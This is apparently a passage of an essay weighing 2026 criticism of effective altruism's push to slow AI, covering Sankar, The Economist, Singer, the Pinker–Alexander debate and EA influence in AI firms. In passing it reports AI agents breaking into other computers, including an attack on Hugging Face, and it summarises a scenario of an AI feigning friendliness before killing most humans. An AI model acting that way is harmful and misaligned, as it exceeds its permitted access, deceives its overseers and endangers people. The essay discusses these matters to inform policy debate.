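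The line about shrimp distorts a real argument. Rethink Priorities has tried to estimate how much different animals can suffer or flourish, and DataRepublican says those estimates give 32 shrimp the same moral weight as one person. Farmers kill between 400 billion and a trillion shrimp a year. At that ratio, they are equivalent to 12 to 31 billion people, more than the world's population, so an effective altruist who trusts the figures will want to spend some money on improving how farmers treat shrimp. Rethink Priorities says it isn't measuring absolute worth, and many people in the movement give only to charities that help humans.

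Readers who find the shrimp calculation absurd have a reason to distrust effective altruists' judgement about unfamiliar questions, but they learn very little about AI from it. The case for slowing AI doesn't depend on any view about shrimp, since an AI catastrophe of the kind Coxon described would kill American families along with everyone else.

### Shyam Sankar's vanguard

Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, made the charge of elitism most fully. He published an essay in The Free Press on September 14, the day of Trump's phone call. The argument of Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, goes roughly like this:

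1. Effective altruists claim to rank everyone's competing needs with one calculus, so they think they can work out what is best for people who never asked them.
2. The calculus gives no special weight to Americans, to human beings or to a person's own children.
3. Overlapping institutions and fortunes connected with the movement finance both the building of AI and the effort to govern it.
4. These people are trying to restrict ordinary Americans' access to the most important technology of the century.

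Sankar concludes that they are "the Leninist vanguard of the algorithmic age". Lenin's vanguard was a small group of revolutionaries who believed they understood where history was going and that this entitled them to make everyone else comply. Sankar also uses Sam Bankman-Fried as a warning. Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the movement's most famous donor and promised to give his fortune away to protect humanity. But he had stolen billions from his customers, and he is now serving a 25-year sentence.

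The comparison to a vanguard has some merit, because someone who believes she has calculated what is best for trillions of people may grow impatient with voters who disagree. But a vanguard also claims the right to overrule those voters, as Lenin's party did when it lost the 1917 election for Russia's Constituent Assembly and shut the assembly down after one day. SB 1047's supporters instead responded to Newsom's veto by coming back the next year with a weaker bill.

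The last step of Sankar's argument is also doubtful. SB 53 and Amodei's evaluators don't take any AI product away from anyone. His complaint does apply to the draft treaty from Yudkowsky's institute, which would keep people from getting more powerful systems and limit the chips they could own. But the institute is one of the most extreme groups close to the movement, and Sankar directs his complaint at everyone who wants a slower pace.

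The charge of being a vanguard fits better when he aims it at effective altruists who build AI. A few people believed they understood the dangers better than others did, so they decided, without first asking the public, that they should be the ones to develop the technology. If that makes them a vanguard, the remedy would be to put the companies under laws that other people write, which is close to what many supporters of restraint want.

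### The Economist and critics on the left

The Economist made a more sympathetic version of the criticism two weeks later in an editorial, which Hindustan Times also published under the title *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*. It called the movement "admirable, but dangerous", praised its commitment to evidence and said its members had repeatedly predicted AI's rapid progress. It also said the administration's attacks were too crude.

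The Economist's main objection is to the moral arithmetic. It argues that nobody can weigh the interests of billions of living people, let alone those of future generations, and that in a crude calculation even a small chance of extinction outweighs the needs of people alive today. It fears that someone with a spreadsheet and a grand claim about humanity's future could easily become a central planner. It also cites Lenin as someone who thought intellectuals understood the workers' interests better than the workers did.

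The Economist then argues that a small group of powerful people could make the same mistake that effective altruists fear from a powerful AI, which is to pursue a single objective that turns out to be fatally wrong. This is a good argument for spreading power among people with different values, but it doesn't support developing AI faster. It applies equally to executives who maximise profit and to officials whose only aim is to beat China.

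Critics on the left mostly object to the movement's relationship with money. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* accuses it, and longtermists especially, of giving rich people a moral excuse for their wealth, since almost any fortune looks justified if its owner plans to save the world with it. The article concedes that this isn't true of everyone in the movement and that humbler members often fund worthy projects. Amy Schiller, a fundraiser and academic interviewed in the Associated Press's *Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings his giving movement*, thinks that choosing charities by numbers misses benefits that are hard to count, such as those of a children's theatre that transforms a small rural community.

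Sankar worries that effective altruists will hold back American industry, while The New Republic accuses them of providing cover for the industry's owners. These accusations differ, but both are about rich donors whom nobody elected, a complaint that would remain even if everyone agreed about the danger of AI.

### Replies from Singer and the Centre for Effective Altruism

The philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay on famine inspired the movement's founders, answered the administration several times. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026), he says that donations directed by GiveWell, an organisation that looks for highly effective charities, should save more than 340,000 lives. He puts those donations at $1.4 billion there, and at over $2.6 billion in a newspaper column, *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* ("Trump's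 misguided war on effective altruism"). Either total implies a low cost per life, about $4,100 or $7,600.

In December he told the Associated Press that it was a "complete mischaracterization" to say the movement was all about slowing down AI. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said much the same in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He said AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but global health and development have received much more money for many years. He also admitted that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them sincerely, and that its members could explain them better. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the donation platform Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement had no leader, even though this meant sometimes nobody told its story.

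These replies rebut the memo, because a movement that spends most of its money on the health of the world's poor isn't an AI lobby with a charitable front. They are weaker against Sankar, because a group can save hundreds of thousands of lives and still have too much influence over one technology. The lack of a leader makes a coordinated plot less likely, but it also leaves the public with nobody to hold responsible for what the movement's richest donors do.

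Singer adds that a survey by The Economist found majority support for effective altruism among people familiar with its tenets, and contrasts this with Trump's very low approval rating. The comparison isn't fair, because pollsters ask the general public about Trump, whereas most Americans have never heard of effective altruism. Those who have learned about it are probably more sympathetic than average. If a tenth of the public knew its ideas and 60% of those approved, its supporters would make up 6% of the public. The survey does suggest that people who learn what the movement believes are not generally put off by it, though the memo's author evidently hoped they would be.

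The attacks may even have helped the movement. Robinson said it was "on an up right now" after several bad years following Bankman-Fried's fall, and that people had become curious about it.

### Pinker and Alexander on whether the fear is reasonable

The psychologist Steven Pinker has long been sceptical that AI will wipe out humanity. In September the blogger Scott Alexander, who is prominent in the rationalist community, challenged him to a public debate for money. Pinker declined because he thinks competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. He set out his objections in an open letter instead, and the two argued in print until late November.

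Pinker's first objection was to the idea of superintelligence. He thinks people who fear it treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to humans to AI and ends in omniscience. In his view, a real mind is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

Alexander replied that his argument needs only the fact that each generation of OpenAI's models has been more capable than the last. He cited research finding that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' test scores, so a model that is better at one kind of task tends to be better at the others. He also mentioned a 2017 joke paper with a mock proof that machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions. A snake is longer than a person but less tall, yet a cruise ship is bigger than both.

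Alexander could also point to Pinker's record. In 2022 they argued over early models that couldn't count the trophies on a table after someone added one to two. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes, Pinker doubted it, and the next model got the sum right. In 2023 Pinker doubted that progress would be exponential. Alexander admits that progress will level off some day, but he sees no good reason to expect this just short of human ability.

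He seems clearly right about this part. But Pinker's point about experiments still holds, because even a system that scores perfectly on every test would have to run trials to find out whether a drug works. Needing trials would slow an AI that required new science to do harm. It would be less of an obstacle to one that could do harm with existing knowledge, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed no scientific discoveries.

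Alexander has to show that AI will become more capable, and he also needs a reason to think it would turn on us. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker criticizes *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped write in 2025. In one of its endings, an AI pretends to be friendly, cures most diseases, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons once people get in the way of its factories. Pinker remarks that 2027 is about six weeks away, though the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030. A scenario this detailed is very unlikely to come true exactly as written, because each added detail makes it less probable. Readers can easily forget this because vivid details also make a story more believable.

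Alexander has put the chance that AI will drive humanity extinct at between one in five and one in three. At odds that high, a year's delay is worthwhile for people now alive, on the earlier calculation, even if it removes only a few per cent of the risk. Most of the practical disagreement between Alexander and Pinker is therefore about the probability of extinction. Pinker distinguishes AI safety from AI doom, so he can reject Alexander's odds and still want developers to test their systems.

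The incidents of 2026 bear on that probability. Suppose someone began the year thinking there was a 5% chance that people would lose control of advanced AI. If she considers attacks like the one on Hugging Face three times as likely in a world where that will happen as in one where it won't, her odds should rise from 1:19 to 3:19, a probability of about 14%. Someone who considers such attacks equally likely in either case shouldn't change her estimate. Effective altruists had warned for about a decade that AI systems might not follow our wishes, and Singer and The Economist both count the recent incidents in their favour. A break-in is far less serious than extinction, but anybody can examine it as evidence, whatever they feel about AI.

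### Effective altruists inside the AI companies

Sankar is right that people with ties to the movement have real power in the AI industry. According to The Economist, effective altruists helped start OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is Dario's sister and the wife of Holden Karnofsky, a leading effective altruist who used to run Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic.

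Anthropic's leaders distance themselves from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with "that terminology", and Dario Amodei has also said that he isn't a member. They may well mean it, but *Misanthropic Altruism*, a hostile essay in Compact, claims that many people dropped the name after Bankman-Fried's disgrace and kept the ideas. Voters trying to understand who influences AI would learn more from public records of who funds the companies, sits on their boards and pays for their evaluators than from asking executives what they call themselves.

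The money is about to grow. Compact says that six grantmakers aligned with the movement gave away $1.25 billion in 2025. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), also hostile, predicts that when OpenAI and Anthropic go public, well over $100 billion that employees and founders have pledged to good causes could become available. At the 2025 rate, $100 billion would fund 80 years of giving. Much of the money will probably go to causes unconnected to AI, and Singer hopes it will go to people in extreme poverty. But if even a tenth went to influencing AI policy, those donors could outspend almost everyone else in the debate.

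The insiders' use of their power doesn't look much like a plan to stop AI. They created more competition by founding new companies, and The Economist thinks they have probably sped up progress. Coxon accused Anthropic itself of racing towards superintelligence. The insiders might be better described as divided, with many finding it hard to slow down a business once they were running one.

### Whether the alarm was a campaign

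Sacks accuses the companies of stirring up fear for profit. They certainly have commercial interests in how a slowdown works. Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and a law halves everyone's speed. The rival would need 12 months to reach the leader's current position, so the leader would gain. A company that has to stop training because its agents keep breaking into other people's computers also loses less if its competitors have to stop too. OpenAI was in roughly that position when Altman said in September that he would welcome national safety requirements.

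But the alarm was expensive for the people who raised it. Amodei's essay lowered technology share prices while his own company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon left before his equity vested, according to NDTV, so he gave up money to speak out. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (TheZvi), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the related point that companies that wanted to spread fear would hardly discourage their own staff from talking about extinction. When Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, interviewed people from AI companies on the subject, most of those willing to speak had already left.

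The Stanford Review alleges more broadly that effective altruists made a "premeditated effort" to use the July attack, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation to win support for a slowdown. It shows that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*, and that people at Guidelight and funders of Encode are connected to the movement. Some of these connections are real. Page Hedley of Guidelight spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked for one of the movement's grantmakers.

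Other links are poorly supported. The Stanford Review ties Hedley's colleague Steven Adler to effective altruism through his time at the Roots of Progress Institute. It calls the institute's founder an effective altruist, but the founder's blog published the essay rejecting both effective altruism and e/acc. The Review also says that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the movement, leads the Future of Life Institute, although Max Tegmark is its president. By standards this loose, an investigator could link nearly anyone in AI research to effective altruism in one or two steps.

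Organisers can arrange a letter within a week of an incident, but they can't make 1,300 employees sign a public request to slow down their own employers. They also didn't cause OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Effective altruists did help build the organisations that were ready to respond, as any movement does when it expects trouble, but that has no bearing on whether the warning is true.

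Many people who dislike effective altruism also worry about AI. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'* calls the popular versions of the movement's ideas a mix of the absurd and the nonsensical. Its author says that the number of believers among AI's critics gives him pause, but that this doesn't mean AI is fine. In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the idea of superintelligence but still wants outsiders to intervene in the AI companies, because he thinks people willing to risk a catastrophe for a futurist vision are too strange to act reasonably. Most Americans told pollsters that autumn that AI was developing too fast, and few of them can have got this view from effective altruism, since most had never heard of it.

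### Officials who reject restraint

Sankar says effective altruists agree only that "you should not be in control" of the future. But rejecting restraint leaves the decisions with the AI companies, where by his own account effective altruists are especially powerful. The more their influence there worries him, the more reason he has to want elected officials to supervise them. He could answer that effective altruists would write the rules too, but that is a reason to watch who drafts the law. He could also answer that competition will dilute their power, but that will take time, and the delay may matter.

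Trump has a much better claim to decide than any donor or executive, since Americans elected him and can vote for someone else. Legislators can also contest his view. Nate Soares, who leads Yudkowsky's institute, told a reporter that about six members of Congress came to a Washington meeting meant for one and asked how much time was left. Soares could only try to persuade them, which is how an unelected expert ought to influence policy.

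But Trump also decides for people who can't vote him out, including everyone in other countries. And the next president won't take office until January 2029, so if Coxon's colleagues are right about the end of the decade, American voters may get little chance to correct a mistake. By saying that a strong president is the only guardrail AI needs, Trump asks the public to rely on one man's judgement of a danger he calls imaginary. That concentrates the decision more than the proposals in Amodei's essay, which would let outsiders inspect the companies and require several of them to agree.

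The Defense Department's part in the campaign is harder to defend. It is a customer of the AI companies, it had been fighting with one of them over a contract, and it used an official account to tell citizens that a philosophy many of them hold is un-American. Officials are entitled to argue that a slowdown would help China, and they could publish their estimates of the danger and of the harm a delay would do, which people could check, unlike the slogan.
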